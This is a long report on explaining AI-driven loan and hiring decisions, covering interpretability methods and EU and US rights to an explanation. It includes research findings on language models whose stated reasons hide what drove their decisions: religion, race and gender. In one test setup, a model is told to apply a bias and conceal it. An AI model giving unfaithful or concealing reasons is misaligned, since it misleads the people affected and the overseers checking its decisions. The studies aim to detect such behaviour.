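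The change extends beyond the two companies. Orgad and colleagues, who come from universities and several companies, propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. At a 2025 workshop devoted to this aim, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently practical. Orgad and colleagues still see some value in exploratory research, and some of the useful methods they cite grew out of work that had no application when it was published.

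### The case for full understanding

Critics of the change think it will favor the wrong research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability takes more resources than testing a model's outputs, yet practical benchmarks compare the two only on results. In its view, the methods that improve a score will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example, since they can invent content and don't show which part of an activation produced a description.

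One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be used. A team that funds only work with a foreseeable benefit within ten years might miss the most important results. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, who also joined the discussion, thought the field should have foreseen this outcome.

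The best argument for full understanding is that it could reveal behaviour nobody has tested for. testingthewaters recalls that one of the field's original purposes was to anticipate problems, including in models that do not exist yet. A proxy task measures success on a problem researchers have already identified. A description of the whole mechanism could in principle also cover inputs nobody has tried, just as someone reading a program can find a fault in a branch that has never run.

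Cammarata believes this is more feasible than the field had assumed. He says his improved InceptionV1 is the first substantial neural network he feels he mostly understands. He wants AI agents to study the neurons and circuits of language models on a large scale, and says he found similarly readable neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But descriptions of single neurons have not yet produced an explanation of a whole language model that passes the tests for circuits.

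Interference between features is one of the main obstacles to reading a network's weights like a program. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue that even with a perfect list of features, many connections between them would be misleading. When features overlap, a component that reads one also picks up interference from the others. This interference looks like a real connection in the weights, although the model may gain nothing from it.

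To find such connections, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms. In the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had already found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Deleting these connections would make the model far easier to read. But the features they link may still be active together on an unusual input, and unusual inputs are the main reason to want a full description.

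## What a person affected by a decision can demand

Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know why and whether they can challenge the decision, and has little use for a full description of the model. European and American laws give them narrower rights than that, which differ in the kinds of decision they cover and how much the lender must disclose.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

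The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

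Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone may ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. It normally has one month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give similar information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data.

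The word "solely" excludes many decisions. If a loan officer weighs a model's output against other information and then decides, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant may have no claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). But a lender can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the agency, even though the agency did not refuse the loan. How strongly the lender must draw on the score depends on the facts of each case.

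For years, lawyers disagreed about whether these articles give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi relied partly on this in 2017 when they argued that the right did not exist. The CJEU ruled in 2025 that it does, in a case about a phone contract.

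### CK and the phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction.

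That decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, accepted the existing information as sufficient. CK challenged the city in Vienna's Administrative Court. To enforce the 2019 decision, the court had to determine exactly what the agency owed her, so it appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose:

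- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the agency would have to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and the six months after hers.

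The Vienna court wanted such a check because the information the agency had given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment sent to the phone company had led to a refusal. The court reasoned that the right of access would be worthless if an organisation could give a false explanation that no one could detect. It asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" requires.

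The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach that result. The judges relied mainly on the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest decisions, and people can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons.

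The judges also compared how the regulation's language versions describe the information. It must be useful in the Dutch version, relevant in the Romanian and significant in the Spanish, while the English "meaningful" can also suggest that it should be intelligible. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must both include what matters and be understandable.

They therefore concluded that an organisation can't comply by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. But a system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The person must at least be able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used in the decision, and how.

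The judges suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and an applicant scores 580. The lender could tell the applicant that a monthly income of €2,400 instead of €2,100 would have raised the score to 605, enough for the loan, while two more years at the same address would have raised it only to 590. The applicant could also check whether the lender had recorded their income correctly.

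This is close to the counterfactual explanation described in the introduction, but the judgment only suggests it as one possibility for the national court to consider. The judgment doesn't specify how many alternatives an organisation must test, or whether the organisation may choose the ones that make its decision look most reasonable.

The words "actually applied" may matter more in the long run. The CJEU held that, if the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the result given to CK, the agency must explain the difference. So a plausible account of how such an agency usually scores people would not be enough if it produced CK's score in another way. But the judgment doesn't give CK a direct way to check whether an explanation is true. The judges did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures as a general minimum, and a list of other people's scores would raise privacy questions.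 A person who suspects a false explanation will usually need a data protection authority or a court to investigate.

### When the explanation contains a trade secret

A credit agency has a commercial reason to keep its scoring method secret, since competitors could copy it and applicants could tailor their answers to it. Under the GDPR, access to personal data should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but protecting those rights must not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

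The CJEU held that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

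An organisation therefore can't decide for itself that secrecy outweighs the applicant's interest. The applicant may still see less than the authority does, and different authorities could weigh the two interests differently.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 to list the cases in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* describes another part of the proposal, which covers when an organisation may charge for an access request or refuse one as unfounded or excessive. This affects explanations because people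 use access requests to claim them under Article 15.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

The change to Article 22 may not survive. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped it. For now, Articles 15 and 22 apply in their original form, as the CJEU interpreted them in CK's case.

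### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a separate right to an explanation. This right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers many decisions that the GDPR may miss. The current wording is on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

The right belongs to any person affected by a decision that a deployer, meaning an organisation using the system professionally, has taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, choosing between job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The right does not cover the listed systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental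 rights. Because the person only has to consider the decision harmful, an applicant does not have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the decision and the main reasons for it. A lender that refused a loan might explain that the model recommended refusal and a loan officer followed the recommendation after checking the applicant's income. It might give as the main reason that the applicant's debts were too high relative to that income. The lender must explain this even if it bought the system from another company.

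How much the decision must depend on the system is uncertain. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, which is narrower than Article 86. Suppose a loan officer uses a model's risk estimate as one of five considerations. An applicant could argue that the officer decided partly on the basis of the output, and the lender could reply that the estimate was not the main basis. A recital can't override an article's wording, so the applicant seems to have the better argument, but a court could use the recital to limit the right.

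Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), accepts that the GDPR takes precedence where it gives a person a right to an explanation. A fully automated refusal would therefore normally fall under the GDPR, and a refusal by a loan officer who relied on a model's output would fall under Article 86. The words "to the extent" allow both to apply, for example if a GDPR explanation covered the applicant's data but not the system's role in the decision.

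BEUC argues that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise possible violations of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authority that supervises the system. Recital 171 gives this some support, because it describes the explanation as a basis for exercising other rights. A description of the system's role could also show whether anyone had overseen it. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, and only a broad reading would extend that to flaws in the data used to develop the system.

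The article sets no deadline or format for a reply. BEUC has asked for official guidelines that would encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request and require them to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The AI Act's main rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gave that date for Article 86. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

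For systems listed in Annex III, the amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of developers and deployers, including those on documentation and human oversight. The amendment does not change or postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so formally that article has applied since 2 August 2026.

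But the right depends on rules that do not yet apply. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and a creditworthiness system is high-risk because it is listed in Annex III and Article 6(2) classifies the systems listed there as high-risk. Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also lists the classification rules among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III before December 2027. An applicant could answer that the annex already identifies the systems, and that the legislators chose which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86.

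Even if the applicant won that argument, they would face a second obstacle. Article 111(2), as amended, exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply in December 2027, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Under the Act, operators include deployers, such as a lender using a system in December 2026. So if the system does not yet count as high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it, and if it does count, the exemption appears to apply.

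On this reading, applicants can't enforce Article 86 against private lenders before 2 December 2027. The best objection to this reading is that it would leave the article's 2026 starting date with almost no effect. The amendment's recital on the exemption is also mainly about giving developers more time, which has little to do with a lender's duty to explain its own decision. A court could use these points to interpret the exemption more narrowly. Until one does, an applicant who relies only on Article 86 has a weak claim.

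According to the same recital, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model once the first unit has lawfully been put on the market. A lender that starts using an unchanged 2026 system in 2029 could therefore claim it too. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change in design, but the effect of smaller updates is unclear. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

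Borrowers may have a more useful right in the meantime. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit covers most ordinary loans of up to €100,000, and national laws must apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask the lender to review the decision. The processing only has to form part of the assessment, so a loan officer's involvement does not remove these rights. But the rights depend on the borrower's country having put the directive into national law.

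### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions since 1976. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B sets out the details.

A lender's duty to explain arises when it takes "adverse action". This usually means refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, but it can also mean closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. After receiving a completed application, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. For consumer credit, the notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The lender then has 30 days from the request to provide them.

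The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It can't just refer to its internal policies or state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for a low score, the lender must include it in the notice, even if the applicant can't see the connection with repaying a loan.

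The duty is otherwise quite limited. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It also does not have to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

The commentary also lets lenders choose between methods of finding the principal reasons, and these methods can rank the same scored factors differently. Suppose a scoring system gives an applicant 20 points for income and 15 for time in their current job. One accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. If those people averaged 35 points for income and 25 for time in the job, the applicant fell furthest behind on income, by 15 points compared with 10 for time in the job. Another accepted method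 compares the applicant with all applicants. If they averaged 40 and 45, the applicant fell furthest behind on time in the job, by 30 points compared with 20 for income.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. In 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form if that does not reflect the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

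These circulars are guidance and may no longer reflect the bureau's policy, since the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which apply whatever the status of the circulars. The ban on inaccurate reasons also has a basis in the official commentary, which is much older than either circular.

### Colorado and California

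State laws extend the duty to give reasons beyond credit. The best-known example, which Colorado passed in 2024, as first enacted covered decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care in which an AI system was a substantial factor. After an adverse decision, the organisation would have to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed, and identify the types and sources of the data. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

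This version required more than Regulation B, because an organisation would have to separate the system's contribution from everything else that influenced the decision. But the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 while considering changes. The 2024 wording therefore shows what Colorado first intended to require, but it is not a reliable guide to what a person there can demand in December 2026.

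California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on using automated technology to make decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. Under the rules, which took effect in January 2026, a consumer can ask what a business used the technology for, how the technology's logic produced an output about them, what the outcome was and how the business used the output to reach it. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

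The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. As with the GDPR, a dispute may therefore depend on what the reviewer actually did.

California's privacy law also exempts much of the personal information that lenders collect under federal financial privacy law, so a refused borrower there will often have to rely on Regulation B. Regulation B does not protect job applicants, but a rejected applicant may be able to use the state rules.

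### The duties compared

| Duty | What triggers it | What the person can get | Main limit or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A request about a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data | How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rules; an authority or court may limit disclosure to protect trade secrets |
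| AI Act, Article 86 | A request about a significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Probably of little use before 2 December 2027; unchanged older systems may stay exempt |
| EU consumer credit directive | A request about a credit assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision | Depends on national law; excludes some loans |
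| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refusal of credit or another adverse action | Specific principal reasons that reflect the factors actually considered | The lender need not explain how a factor counted, and may choose between methods of ranking reasons |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as first enacted | An adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | The legislature postponed it in order to consider changes |
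| California's rules on automated decisions | A request about a significant decision in which technology replaced human judgement | The purpose and logic of the system, the outcome, and how the business used the output | Existing users have until 1 January 2027; much lending data is exempt |

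## Explaining one refused application from inside the model

An invented case can show how far each kind of explanation would meet these duties. A lender gives a language model a loan application from a woman called Mara and instructs it to output "approve" or "refuse". Mara earns €2,300 a month and pays €900 a month on existing debts. Her file also includes an eight-month gap in employment and a postcode where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The model outputs "refuse".

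Mara needs an explanation that is true of this decision, specific to her, understandable without technical training, and useful for contesting the refusal. To see which methods could provide one, suppose we know exactly how the model reached its answer. Its "preference" is its score for "approve" minus its score for "refuse", and it refuses when this is below zero. For the lender's typical applicant, who earns €2,800, pays €500 on debts, has no gap and lives elsewhere, the preference is 3.0. The differences in Mara's file lower it to −1.2:

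| Difference from the typical applicant | Effect on the preference |
|---|---|
| Income of €2,300 instead of €2,800 | −0.8 |
| Repayments of €900 instead of €500 | −1.4 |
| Gap in employment | −0.6 |
| Postcode | −0.2 |
| Gap and postcode together | a further −1.2 |

Because of the last row, a gap in employment counts three times as much against applicants who live in Mara's area as against applicants elsewhere. Mara would want to know this, but the lender doesn't know it either.

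### Factor scores and reruns

SHAP splits the joint effect equally between the gap and the postcode. A rerun means changing one fact to the typical applicant's value and running the model again.

| Fact | Factor score (SHAP) | Preference after changing only this fact | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments | −1.4 | 0.2 | approve |
| Gap in employment | −1.2 | 0.6 | approve |
| Income | −0.8 | −0.4 | refuse |
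| Postcode | −0.8 | 0.2 | approve |

Income and postcode have the same factor score, but a different postcode would have got Mara the loan and a typical income would not. SHAP assigns only half of the joint effect to the postcode, although changing the postcode removes all of it.

Factor scores also depend on the comparison. If the lender compares Mara with a typical applicant from her own area, the postcode scores 0 and the gap scores −1.8. Both calculations are correct, but a lender that compared applicants with others from their own area would never list the postcode among its reasons.

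Calculating the scores for a language model takes many runs. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) calculated them in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* for three small open models that estimated whether real borrowers on the American platform LendingClub would repay. Each application contained 21 facts, so an exact calculation would need about two million combinations. They used an approximation that took about 440 runs per application.

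Reruns come closer to what Mara needs, because they show how the model behaves on her own file and are easy for her to understand. But a single rerun may mislead. A preference of −1.2 gives "approve" a probability of 23%. If the lender's software picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it would approve Mara's unchanged file 23% of the time and the version with a different postcode 55% of the time. The lender would need dozens of runs of each version to be sure of the difference.

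The lender also chooses which facts to change. It might tell Mara that €400 less in monthly repayments would have got her the loan. This is true, and she could act on it, but she would still not know about the postcode.

### The model's written reasons

The model might write that repayments take up 39% of Mara's income and that her employment gap suggests unstable earnings. Both the repayments and the gap did count against her. She could dispute the second point by explaining why she was out of work, but she would not learn that the gap would have mattered much less if she had lived elsewhere.

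*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in loan decisions. The researchers gave seven models 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model suggested facts that might affect the decision and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one of those facts. The researchers called a fact's influence unstated if the two versions had significantly different approval rates and the model cited the fact as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

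Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Gemma 3 27B gave a 4.8-point advantage to applications that suggested good English and a 4.4-point advantage to those in a formal tone. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned personal characteristics much more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant.

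To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method detected 85% of these biases and always got their direction right. Its main weakness is that rewriting an application can change more than the intended fact. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested facts for this reason, but it may have missed others.

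These results describe groups of applicants. Changing the religion could produce a difference of 3.7 points by turning 150 refusals into approvals and 57 approvals into refusals. The researchers also collected only one answer per version, so a change in any one pair could be due to chance. To learn whether the postcode affected Mara's refusal, someone would still have to rerun her own file.

A model's own account of how it generally uses a fact is unreliable. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four open models whether each factor would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on three financial predictions, then compared the answers with SHAP scores. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would give 33%. The researchers suspect that the models judged factors by their names. These were small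 models from 2024, so current ones may do better. In the LendingClub study by AlMarri and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its factor scores indicated the opposite at high ratios.

### What a probe and a graph would add

If the lender can read the model's activations, it could train a probe on files from people whose ethnic origin it knows. The probe might give a 90% chance that Mara belongs to an ethnic minority, perhaps only because the activations contain her postcode.

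The lender could test whether the model used this information by setting the activity along the probe's direction to a neutral value and running the model again. If the preference rose from −1.2 to −0.5, the edit would have half the effect of changing the postcode. The postcode would then seem to count partly as a sign of ethnic origin, unless the same direction also carries other information, such as how poor the area is. The model would still refuse the loan, so Mara could not claim that this influence alone caused the refusal.

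An attribution graph might contain two main paths to "refuse". In one, income and repayments activate a feature for heavy debts. In the other, the gap and the postcode both activate a feature labelled "unstable". This would suggest that the gap and the postcode work together, which reruns that change one fact at a time can't show. Reruns that change both could also reveal it, because the preference would rise by only 2.0, less than the 3.2 total from the separate changes. But a file with 21 facts has 210 pairs to test, and the graph would suggest which pairs to test first.

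The lender would then have to confirm the path by changing those features. It might not reach this step, since many graphs give no clear explanation. If the test confirmed the path, the lender could tell Mara that her employment gap counted more because of where she lives.

| Method | True of this decision? | Specific to Mara? | Understandable? | Useful for contesting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor scores | Depends on the comparison and the approximation | Yes | As a short list of reasons | Partly; they don't show what would change the result |
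| Reruns | Yes, with enough repetitions | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the facts someone tests |
| Written reasons | Mara can't tell | They appear to be | Yes | They may direct her to the wrong issue |
| Probe | Shows what information is present, not whether it counted | Yes, but it may be wrong about her | With an expert's help | As grounds for further tests |
| Attribution graph | Only if interventions confirm it | Yes | With an expert's help | Yes, if it shows how the postcode counted |

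### The closest experiment: hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined several of these tests on hiring decisions. They tested four closed models (two versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B and three Gemma models). Each model decided whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs. The researchers used real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

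With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. For Mistral, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In the closed models, they persisted after the researchers removed the language about diversity from the description of Meta's culture.

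When the closed models had to give reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched these written reasons for references to race or gender, had GPT-4o check them too, and found none. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision along with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again found none. In one case, Claude's stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her skills from government work were transferable. One of its stated reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, was that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

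Next, the researchers edited the open models' internal activity. From a separate set of synthetic examples, they found the directions that distinguish Black from White people and men from women. At every layer and token, they replaced the activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

for each direction u, which has length 1. Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along that direction. If those averages were 4 and −2, the edit would set every reading to 1. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1.

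The edit also worked on a less direct signal. The researchers replaced the names on the résumés with membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Several models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit reduced this gap too, even though it had been found using explicit signals such as names. In Mara's file, the postcode could act as a similar signal.

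The paired résumés were otherwise identical, so the experiment is strong evidence that names and pronouns affected who got an interview. The edits also show that most of the effect in the open models depended on directions related to race and gender. But no single model provides all the evidence, since the researchers checked the written reasons of closed models and edited only open ones.

The edits may also have changed more than the bias. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points after the edit, from 53.5% to 67.0%. If the edit had only closed racial and gender gaps of 12 points each by raising the less favoured groups to the others' rates, overall acceptance would have increased by at most 12 points.

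The experiment provides much less evidence about the reasons for any one decision. Most candidates would have got the same answer under either name, and a rejected candidate would still not know which skill or job had counted against them. Karvonen and Marks also used sparse autoencoder features to look for signs of bias in models that seemed fair on simple prompts. Models with more features related to race or gender seemed to become more biased, but they had too few models and too many ways to analyse them to draw a firm conclusion.

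### How experts judge explanations

Sovrano and colleagues, whose ratings of SHAP and LIME the introduction mentioned, ranked ten explanation methods by how well they suit different parts of the EU's AI Act. For an individual explanation under Article 86, they averaged scores for faithfulness (whether a method identifies the factors that mattered and no others), robustness (whether its results are stable) and sparsity (whether it names only a few factors). SHAP came first with 0.80, the average of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, came second with 0.68. By the same formula, a program that generates counterfactuals scores 0.67, mainly because its results can change between runs.

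The researchers started from ChatGPT's estimates and revised all of them, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The perfect score for faithfulness assumes exact SHAP values, which usually require more computation than a lender could practically run on a language model. The ranking covers only methods that work from outside the model, so it doesn't compare them with probes or attribution graphs. It also has no separate score for whether a person could use the explanation to contest a decision.

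State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, gave nine legal experts a questionnaire about a refused credit application and conducted six follow-up interviews. The experts generally found the explanations of the refusal hard to understand and incomplete. They were evenly split on whether a customer could use SHAP scores for an individual case to contest the refusal, while a small majority thought counterfactuals would be suitable. But they mostly thought that neither would let the customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expected customers to like a counterfactual because they could improve their finances and apply again, but thought it would not help in assessing discrimination. Similarly, telling Mara to reduce her repayments could help her apply again, but it would not help her assess whether the refusal was discriminatory.

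The experts saw plots, tables and rules with short descriptions, and several thought plain text would be clearer, so a lender could present the same information better. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports similar complaints from interviews with eight legal, business and technical experts, one of whom called SHAP too technical for most users. Some of these experts also feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations to satisfy vague rules. Both studies are small, and the one by State and colleagues used a conventional credit model.

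A language model can write an explanation of a decision, but some applicants may get a better one than others. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios about credit, hiring, medicine and law, each with a decision already made for the model to explain. Veldanda then changed details such as the person's name to suggest a different group. On average, explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave more separate reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer separate reasons than those for Christians, but this comparison used only eight scenarios. Explanation length did not differ significantly between racial minorities and White people. Asking two of the models to give everyone equally detailed explanations did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

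Veldanda also reports significant differences on all eight measures, but this is weak evidence of unequal treatment because the result doesn't account for which group did better, and almost any two texts differ somewhat in length and wording. Nobody rated how useful the explanations were, and a longer one may be no better. Still, one model sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same situation. If that happened to Mara, she would have much less to contest than another refused applicant.

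### Three views of what Mara should get

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which can help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone examining the inside of the model. In Mara's case, reruns are enough to answer all the questions she is most likely to ask. The study by Arcuschin and colleagues shows that reruns also work on any model.

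This approach depends on someone choosing the right facts to change. A lender has little reason to look for one that would embarrass it. An independent tester might try the postcode but miss something subtler, such as the tone of Mara's application. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find an influence that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to let Mara, or a body acting for her, choose some of the reruns.

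Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models after the fact perpetuates bad practice, and that important decisions should instead use models designed to be readable. The lender could, for example, add points for income and subtract points for debts and gaps in employment. Mara could then check the calculation herself, and anyone who read the model could see whether it penalised gaps more heavily in some postcodes.

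*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) disputes that high-stakes decisions require opaque models and recommends trying to build a readable one that is equally accurate, though some of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed believed that transparent models are less accurate. The LendingClub study gives the paper's view some support. Given one repaid loan and one unpaid loan, LightGBM, a conventional method, would give the repaid one the better score 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because LightGBM was trained on past loans and the language models were not. LightGBM can also combine thousands of decision trees, so it isn't readable in Rudin's sense either. But the result suggests that a lender with a table of past loans has little reason to use a general-purpose language model for the decision.

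A language model is more useful when the file contains letters, bank statements and other free text. Even then, it could extract the facts and leave the decision to a readable points system. Mara could correct a wrong fact, and the rest of the explanation would be exact. The lender would have to limit the model to facts that someone can check, such as the dates of a job. If the lender had the model rate how "stable" Mara's employment was, the postcode could influence the result again.

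Others think that explaining a language model's decisions requires internal evidence, because other explanations can be false or incomplete. The hiring experiment supports this view, since the written reasons never mentioned race or gender and warnings against bias did not reliably work. Internal evidence could also help show whether the model treats Mara's postcode as a sign of ethnic origin or of local house prices, which could matter in a discrimination case. Changing the postcode and rerunning the application shows only that the postcode affects the decision.

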